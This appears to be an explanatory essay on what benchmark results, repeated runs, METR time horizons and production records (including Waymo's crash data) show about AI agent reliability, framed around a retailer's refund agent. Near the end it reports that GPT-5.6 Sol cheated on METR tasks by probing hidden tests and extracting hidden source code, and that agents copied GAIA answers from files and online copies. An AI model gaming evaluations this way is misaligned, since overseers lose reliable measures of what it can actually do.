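None of this makes difficulty useless as a guide. Masud, Alam and Islam (2026), in *BANGLAPLAN*, tested more recent models on 1,000 planning problems written in Bangla, such as arranging appointments, journeys and staff rosters. A problem counted as easy if it involved at most ten constraints and relevant facts, and as hard if it involved more than 20. The researchers fixed these limits before they ran any model. About a quarter of the problems had no solution, and the model had to recognise that. For the problems that could be solved, these are the shares of correct plans:

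| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.0% | 69.0% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking | 91.6% | 59.6% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without thinking | 37.2% | 7.4% | 2.0 |

GPT-6 Luna solved 69% of the hard problems, and its failure rate on them was almost eight times its failure rate on the easy ones. A manager who knew only the 69% figure would be right to expect much better results on the easy problems.

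The last column converts the difference to the scale of the Rasch model by subtracting one value of ln(P / (1 − P)) from the other, where P is the share of correct plans. If the Rasch model held exactly and all the problems in a group were equally difficult, this gap would be the same for every AI model. It is similar for three configurations that range from poor to good, which lends some support to estimating difficulty gaps with other models and applying them to one's own agent. The earlier calculation also assumed a gap of two units between disputes and large refunds. But three configurations are very few, two of them are the same model, and nobody has measured the gap between refunds and disputes.

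An agent can still fail on easy cases often enough to matter. A 4% failure rate on 7,000 small refunds a month would mean 280 failures. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did far better, with 987 of the 1,000 answers correct. Several of its 13 misses were minor, such as a valid plan that broke a tie the wrong way, but in one it scheduled an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test when the required wait was 45 minutes. From these results, the upper bound on the failure rate for similar problems is about 2%.

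In one exception, Qwen3.5-27B with thinking turned off did better on hard problems (67% correct) than on easy ones (54%) when the problems had no solution. This is probably because it called almost half of all the problems impossible, including many that had solutions. Similarly, a refund agent that rejects most complicated claims would look excellent on disputes where the customer was in the wrong, but the retailer could learn very little from that record about how the agent treats customers with a good claim.

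Masud and colleagues reduce difficulty to a single count, and they concede that they did not compare it with the effort people need. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, understanding other people's minds, and how unusual the question is. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and on a sample its ratings correlated well with a consensus of five people.

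Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Its strength on the third scale doesn't help. We couldn't see this from the question's average difficulty.

To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues select questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the demand for that ability, then find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, that level is 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The model is more likely to succeed on questions rated below 4.3, but it can still get some of them wrong. A retailer that wants only one failure in a thousand would have to limit the model to questions rated far below 4.3.

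Across 15 models, a statistical predictor that used these ratings predicted success on individual questions. It did better than predictors based on the questions' wording, especially on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen in training. This is probably the best evidence that results on some tasks can forecast results on others. It also counts against the manager's shortcut, because the forecast needs ratings on many scales and results on thousands of questions, while the manager has only one ranking and ten disputes. The ratings cover only text questions, so they leave out demands that matter for a refund agent, such as using a payment system correctly.

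One scale of difficulty is length. Getting ten simple sums all right is harder than getting one right, although no sum requires more mathematics. If disputes are hard only because they are long, the ten successes are good evidence that the agent can handle shorter cases. Suppose each dispute has ten ordinary steps, which are independent and equally likely to succeed, and any mistake spoils the outcome. If the agent has at least a 74% chance of resolving a dispute, it must have at least about a 97% chance of getting each step right, so the upper bound on the failure rate of one step is about 3%. If disputes are hard because the agent must judge who is lying, success shows skill at that judgement, which a small refund hardly requires.

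### Longer reasoning and tools

A developer might reasonably reply that most of these errors come from models that answer without thinking first. The planning results include Qwen3.5-27B both with and without thinking, using the same weights. Thinking raised its overall score from 30.9% to 80.3% and cut its failure rate on easy solvable problems from 63% to 8%. Thinking helped it far more than size helped the smaller versions of the model, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored its 98.7% with reasoning effort set to low.

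But 8% isn't zero, and models have made other easy errors even with longer reasoning. In an informal trial in January 2026, Sato gave GPT-5.2-Thinking the bracket problem through OpenAI's website. The answers varied and were often wrong. o3-mini, which failed on the coffee and the pen, is also a reasoning model.

Akimitsu found that models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy to the irrelevant passage as models with no reasoning mode. This comparison is weaker than the one with Qwen3.5-27B because it is between different models, which may differ in other ways. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points with or without the passage, and didn't detectably reduce the loss from the passage. When they failed, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models varied their answers.

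Tools should help most where ordinary software already gives exact results. Sato acknowledges that a model that passes every multiplication to a calculator could have an infinite horizon. But the model has to decide to use the calculator. It may do a small sum itself, skip the tool to save time, or mishandle the result. Sato offers these possibilities mainly as reasons for studying models without tools and didn't measure how often they occur, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors an agent with good tools would still make on easy problems.

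The retailer can fix the arithmetic fairly easily by having its own software compute every refund from the order record and never letting the agent do the sum. That doesn't help the agent find the right order or notice that the customer wants an exchange, and it doesn't prevent time-outs in the payment system.

### Why people expect easy tasks to be safe

People expect success on hard tasks to predict success on easy ones because it usually does for other people. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux formalize this expectation in a model much like item response theory, in which success on a hard task is strong evidence of ability and failure on an easy one is strong evidence against it. The reasoning is sound as long as difficulty means how hard a task is for the person or AI being tested.

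They tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the people they recruited, but its results were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Another group of participants still expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people, and they became more optimistic after seeing it solve a hard problem than after seeing it solve an easy one. Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, quotes Raux's summary that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

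ChatGPT 3.5 was about as good on easy problems as on hard ones. A flat relation like this doesn't strictly violate monotonicity, but it contradicts the expectation that a model will do much better on easy problems.

However, people don't generalise from one answer to every other question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants to predict whether an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their prediction. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't revise it. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. In their example, success in college physics may lead people to trust a model with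 elementary maths but not with Japanese literature.

They also explain how a more capable model can produce worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user notices this and gives it only arithmetic problems. All its answers are correct. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it handle the harder calculus, assumes it can do the easier kind, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. A third of its answers are wrong.

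Vafa and colleagues used their data to look for this effect in real models. When the stakes were low, larger models matched people's expectations better, but when the stakes were high, the trend reversed. After a brief exchange, people became too confident in the most capable models, which could then do worse on the questions people chose to give them. The largest models in the study were from GPT-4's generation, so the result may not hold for current ones. The retailer's situation is still uncomfortably similar, because the manager has seen ten impressive results and is about to give the agent 500 irreversible account closures a month.

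In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, experience only partly corrected such beliefs. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two colours, one for those that were easy for people and one for those that were hard. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then made a final assignment of ten problems of each colour. The best plan was to give the AI only the hard ones, which would yield an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving it everything.

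When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% found the best plan. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box" with no human features, 15% gave it everything and 73% found the best plan. The researchers chose success rates to make over-use as tempting as possible, and each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the difference.

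The same habit can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice and was highly accurate overall. They showed parents and expectant parents some of its real errors. These answers were all equally useless, but some misread the question as a person might, for example by explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others gave advice on something unrelated, such as baby food. Of the participants who saw errors that no person would make, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable errors. If the refund agent's first mistake in production were to refund a mug as a sofa, the manager might well switch it off, but one easy failure is no better a reason to do that than ten hard successes were to launch it.

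## What happens when the same task is repeated, reworded or made longer

The retailer's staff ran the refund agent once on each of the ten disputes. The result might have been different if they had run it again on the same file or reworded the complaint. Most agent benchmarks don't show this variation either, because they report one average from a single run of each task.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

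Two measures describe what happens over k independent runs of a task. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed

Testers average either measure over all the tasks in a test. A programmer who can ask for eight versions of a function and keep one that works cares about pass@8. Pass^8 is closer to what the retailer needs, because near-copies of the same request keep arriving and the agent gets one attempt at each.

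Here are three invented agents, each with an average success rate of 90%:

| Agent | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 43% | almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest | 58% | almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

Running each task once wouldn't distinguish these agents, because each would score about 90%. Each would fail about 1,000 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests. But a second attempt would fix nine in ten of the first agent's failures, provided somebody noticed them. Retrying wouldn't help the third agent, though the retailer could find out which requests it fails and give those to its staff.

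For a given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally difficult. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that, in a test on spreadsheets and reports, its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The model's average success rate on a single attempt could then be as low as 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, or as high as 91%, if all the questions were equally hard for it.

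Five runs are too few to estimate accurately how likely an agent is to succeed in all of eight runs. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of a task may have an 80% chance of success on each run, which would give it a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight. It may also have a 95% chance on each run and have been slightly unlucky, and its chance of succeeding in all eight would then be 66%.

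### Repeating hard tasks

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether agents can repeat a success on a hard task. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote 100 requests for changes to real software projects, and the researchers selected these requests because they were difficult for current models. Seven models attempted each request five times. The grading allowed partial credit, and a change received full credit only if it did everything the grader checked.

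| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
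| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

One task had no valid run for Gemini, which leaves 699 pairs of a model and a task. The model earned full credit at least once in 135 of those pairs, but it did so every time in only 26.

The table also shows roughly how well one success predicts the next run. Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 133 of its 500 runs. Of these, 45 were on the nine tasks it always completed, and 88 were on 38 tasks it completed only some of the time. Depending on how those 88 were spread across the 38 tasks, after one success, another run of the same task also earned full credit 57% to 71% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives 73% to 82%. So one success on one of these tasks is good evidence about that task, raising Opus 5.5's expected success rate from 27% to about 60% or 70%. But a buyer who saw one success and expected another on the next run would be wrong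 about a third of the time.

A steady average can hide variation on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied more from run to run than any other model's, but the changes cancelled out across the 100 tasks. Its overall score therefore hardly changed when the researchers repeated the whole test, with an interval of ±0.4 percentage points. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks was much larger, between ±3.3 and ±5.5 points for the seven models. This fits the earlier calculation that repeated runs add little to the effective sample size.

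### Repeating more ordinary work

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks on which failure was likely, while Rabanser and colleagues used a broader selection in their reliability study. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks, such as looking things up on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and cancellations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

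Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the model always chose its most probable next word, but small differences in computation can still send two runs down different paths. The researchers scored the consistency of the outcomes on each task as

(2p − 1)^2

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the measure ignores whether the consistent outcome is a good one.

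Figures from an earlier preprint of the study are too low. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its current results, the old formula overstated the variation between five runs by a factor of 5/4. This pushed the score for any task with both successes and failures below zero, and the software then set it to zero. Four successes out of five therefore scored no better than an even split.

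With the corrected formula, the agents on the tracker average between 0.55 and 0.87 for consistency. The most accurate agent completes 80% of its tasks and scores 0.85. It would get the same score if one run in five ended differently from the other four on 23% of the tasks, and all five runs agreed on the rest. The least accurate agent completes 17% and scores 0.80, presumably because it fails so many tasks on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to approach a task.

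The study's main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose a good deal. "Reliability" there means an average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, which the researchers designed to be separate from accuracy. It isn't the probability of doing the work without failure. On the tracker, this average ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, partly because most agents already score close to 1 for coping with faulty tools and have little room to improve there. A buyer can learn more from the separate scores than from the average.

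One of them measures whether an agent can tell its successes from its failures. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their success rate. But an agent can be right about its average and still not know which tasks it got wrong, so the researchers also measured how often it was more confident in a successful task than in a failed one. Guessing would score 50%. The most accurate agent on the tracker scored 54%, and the best agent on this measure scored 75%. A retailer that let the refund agent decide which disputes to pass to a human would therefore miss many of the ones the agent got wrong.

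The researchers used GAIA's three difficulty levels to check whether any of this depends on how hard a task is. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty, and the direction depended on the model. They had thought outcomes might vary most on tasks of medium difficulty, since an agent should nearly always succeed on easy tasks and fail on very hard ones. Confidence was a slightly worse guide on harder tasks. Even after running each of ten disputes five times, the retailer couldn't predict whether its agent would be more or less consistent on small refunds.

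In the simulated airline, the agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models committed far fewer violations of any kind. The researchers list as a limitation that another language model judged the violations. They also used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and they acknowledge that other researchers might define the scores differently. Because there were only 26 airline tasks, even an agent that completed all of them would have an upper bound of 11% on its failure rate.

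### When three runs are not enough

Repetition matters more when failures are occasional. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark. With three answers per prompt, 82% of model-prompt pairs produced no unsafe or otherwise faulty answers. Broadwater then collected 20 to 100 answers to each prompt, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. Some prompts that had looked safe now produced occasional failures, even when the model always chose its most probable next word. Models with similar scores on the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

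Three answers to a prompt will usually miss a failure that occurs only 5% of the time, while 100 answers will almost always reveal it. Three answers per prompt still give an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, so Broadwater's conclusion that short tests systematically underestimate risk goes too far if it refers to the average. But they can't show which prompts are unsafe, or distinguish a model that always fails on a few prompts from one that sometimes fails on many.

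Part of the twofold difference may also come from the scoring, because the short test gave half-marks to some answers and the long test counted failures. The study has a single author and covers older or small models, so its exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

### The same request in other words

Customers word the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and compared the agents' accuracy on the paraphrases and the original wording. They also ran the tasks with a 20% chance of faults, such as a tool that failed to respond. Twelve of the 15 agents on the tracker kept at least 95% of their accuracy despite the faults, but only two kept that much when the wording changed, and the worst kept 76%. These figures compare averages, so a task that an agent newly fails can cancel out one that it newly solves, and more tasks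 may have changed outcome than the figures show.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 541 instructions from the IFEval benchmark, such as a request for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. They also produced nine variants of each instruction: three rephrasings, three with an additional harmless instruction, and three with a changed requirement, such as "around 450 words". Their metric, reliable@10, is the share of cases in which a model passes the original and all nine variants. It differs from pass^10, which repeats identical wording.

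| Model | Original instruction | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-3-IT-27B | 84.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models. It passed 95.9% of cases on one wording but only 78.4% on all ten versions, so it failed at least one version in more than a fifth of cases. This drop of 17.5 points doesn't by itself show that new wording confuses the model, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance on every version, it would pass all ten in only 66% of cases. The actual figure is higher because its failures tend to fall on the same instructions.

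Some of the related prompts change the task as well as the wording. For example, writing around 450 words is a stricter demand than writing at least 400. Counting only the original and its three rephrasings, GPT-5 passed all four versions in 90.4% of cases. The instructions concern things like length and format in a single answer, so the experiment doesn't test how an agent copes when a customer rephrases a complaint halfway through a conversation.

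The most effective remedy that Dong and colleagues tried was to generate several answers and reject the bad ones. This let Qwen3-4B, a small model, outperform the best of the larger open models. The method uses a high pass@k to produce reliable answers, and it works only if something can recognise a good answer before it takes effect. The refund agent could draft several decisions and have software check them against the order record, but this would have to happen before it sent any payment.

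### Longer tasks

Length also reduces the chance of success. The best-known measurements are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the non-profit evaluator updates as it tests new models. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

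success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a)

Here t is the human time for the task, and a describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%. Both measure task difficulty in human time, not the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter.

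According to METR's report, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the task length by a factor of more than five.

The retailer needs a success rate much closer to 99%, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of grading mistakes, no agent could reach 99% at any length. GPT-5's curve can be extended to 99%, but the result depends on the curve's shape. The last column below instead assumes that the agent has the same 50% horizon and runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work.

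| Success rate | METR's type of curve | Constant risk per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

The two figures in the last row are not measurements, but they show that a 50% horizon of over two hours is little assurance to someone who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred.

An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, even when its average is 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single success on one of these tasks could therefore come from a task GPT-5 always completes or from a lucky run on one it sometimes fails.

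Success can depend more on the kind of work than on its length. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on figures that OpenAI published in November, reports that the company's own coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs down to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI's staff chose what to delegate, so the tasks were not a random sample of their work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can handle.

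### Few tasks at the top of the range

An evaluator needs tasks that a new model sometimes fails, and as models improve, few such tasks are left. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

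Five tasks can't support much more than that. Even if the model had completed all five on its first attempt, the upper bound on its failure rate for tasks of that length would have been 45%. Running each task six times gives 30 runs but still covers only five tasks. METR (2026) again used five tasks in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It called that evaluation preliminary.

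Adding more long tasks makes the estimates more precise. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. With so few informative tasks, the estimates also depend on the details of the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

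### What counts as a success

The rule for judging outcomes can change a result far more than that. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model used an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% horizon depended on how METR treated such runs:

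| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the run out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Leaving out the runs that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so the interval became almost useless. METR regards none of the three estimates as robust. Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for a manager who wants to know how often the required work gets done, as long as the agent would have similar opportunities to cheat in use. This rule can understate the agent's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been unavailable.

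Sometimes a test's flaw is that agents can look up the answers. While preparing the final version of their study, the Princeton researchers found that agents could get GAIA's correct answers from a file on the test machine, and that many had gone straight to copies of the answers online. The researchers closed both routes. Before that, an agent that copied an answer would have earned the same mark as one that worked it out.

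Even when the runs are honest, an agent's score depends on the scoring rule. In the experiment by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Opus 5.5 scored 67% with partial credit, but 27% of its runs earned full credit, and it earned full credit in every run on 9% of the tasks. It ranked ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the first two measures and behind it on the third. The graders also gave zero to any change that broke certain rules, such as the rule against altering the project's own tests, even if the rest of the change worked well. On one task, Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 76%.

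Vrdoljak and colleagues also excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer waiting for a refund would call such a run a failure. Counting the 27 as failures would lower Opus 5.5's share of full-credit runs only from 26.6% to 25.2%, but in a test with few other failures, excluding such runs could change whether an agent is judged reliable.

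Most of these tests have outcomes that software can check. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also included work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent also needs judgement to decide whether a customer is telling the truth about a half-delivered order, and a test that checks only whether the agent paid the amount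 it had decided on would not examine that judgement.

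## Evidence from systems in use

Once the refund agent is live, the retailer no longer has to build a test that resembles the agent's work. Customers supply thousands of cases in their real proportions, including kinds of request that nobody had thought to list. But production records are much weaker evidence about outcomes, because the retailer learns of a failure only if somebody notices and reports it, whereas a tester checks every result against the failure criterion.

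Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests in its first month and 30 customers complain with good reason. The recorded failure rate is 0.3%. A customer who received $20 too little will probably complain, but one who received $20 too much probably won't. If only a third of the wrong refunds lead to complaints, the true rate is 0.9%. If supervisors also stopped 150 wrong decisions before any money moved, the agent itself went wrong on 2.4% of requests. The 0.9% rate describes the agent and its supervisors together, so it stops applying if the retailer removes the supervisors.

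Staff who distrust the agent may also handle the disputes themselves. The record then contains only easy work, and a manager who applies the 0.3% to disputes is extending results from easy tasks to hard ones, which even monotonicity doesn't allow. If the supplier replaces the underlying model three days before the end of the month, only the last 1,000 requests describe the agent in use when the next month starts. Even if none of those requests failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%, ten times the bound from 10,000 requests with no failures.

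Driverless cars have the most developed records of this kind. American regulators require companies to report crashes, and one large operator also publishes its mileage.

### How far a car has to drive

About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the same research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no worse. Their benchmark, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also gives, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the one for a clean record, with miles in place of trials:

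ln(20) / (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a human-level death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

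Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote a 1993 analysis of the limits of software testing, agrees in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He adds that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A company that spent twelve years on the test would surely change its software many times.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it doesn't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the national human rate, about three people would have died over those miles. Waymo considers its mileage too low to show a significant difference in deaths, so it combines them with serious injuries. For the more frequent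 outcomes, it reports large reductions:

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from applying an exact method for counts of rare events to those numbers. They treat the human rate as known, so they leave out any uncertainty about the comparison. Even a count as small as three crashes rules out a human-level rate of serious injury, because human drivers would have had many more.

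To make the comparison fair, Waymo has to match both the kind of driving and the definition of a crash. It takes human crashes from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The retailer would reweight its mix of requests in the same way. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes for both groups. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by the miles of all human-driven vehicles would make people look almost twice as safe as they do when crashed vehicles are counted.

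Human records have unreported failures too. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for the "any reported injury" category to compensate. Without this adjustment, human drivers would have had about 696 such crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes either way, but its announcement in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries depends on the adjustment. Without it, the difference would be about 513 crashes, so "at least" is an overstatement.

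Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an unreviewed study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, tried another way to match the records. They took federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving. They then read the accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Such judgements are subjective, and the study still relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, but its result is in the same direction as the company's.

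Neither analysis covers freeways. Waymo's cities also get little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Results for a single city can also be statistically weak. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had roughly a 15% chance of having none.

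The record also combines every software release Waymo has used, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for a comparison. The cars can get help from a person at a remote centre in unusual situations, so the results reflect the cars and their helpers together. Waymo evaluates each new version separately to decide whether it is safe enough to release, rather than relying on this record. It later uses the crash data to check whether those evaluations work.

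### The port of Bun

Records like this are rare for AI agents, and much of what the public knows about agents comes from accounts of single projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a popular program he created for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The move covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

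The port shows that AI can help one engineer do such a job in under two weeks. But it is only one success in one trial, so the failure rate for similar projects could still be as high as 95%. The half-million lines don't count as separate trials, because they share a model, a plan and a supervisor. Selection also biases the evidence, since people seldom write up ports they abandon.

The conditions were also favourable. It is unusually clear when a port has failed, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Sumner had worked on Bun since 2021, and few buyers of an agent could supply a supervisor who knew the task so well. But finishing in 11 days meant producing almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read closely, so much of the checking must have been automatic. The finished port doesn't show how many mistakes Sumner and those checks caught.

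Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and inferred that the new version of Bun was running on millions of devices. When he wrote in July, the Bun project had released that version only as an early test build. With so many copies in use, even rarely triggered faults should soon cause failures. But Claude Code may use only part of Bun, and running it would not reveal faults in the rest.

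A useful defect record would list failures by severity and hours of use, with the same figures for the Zig version. It would also separate new faults from those faithfully copied from the original. Suppose each version ran for a million hours, and the old one crashed 40 times and the new one 30. Two equally reliable versions would differ by 10 or more crashes about 28% of the time, so this would be weak evidence of improvement. The same rates over ten million hours each would be convincing.

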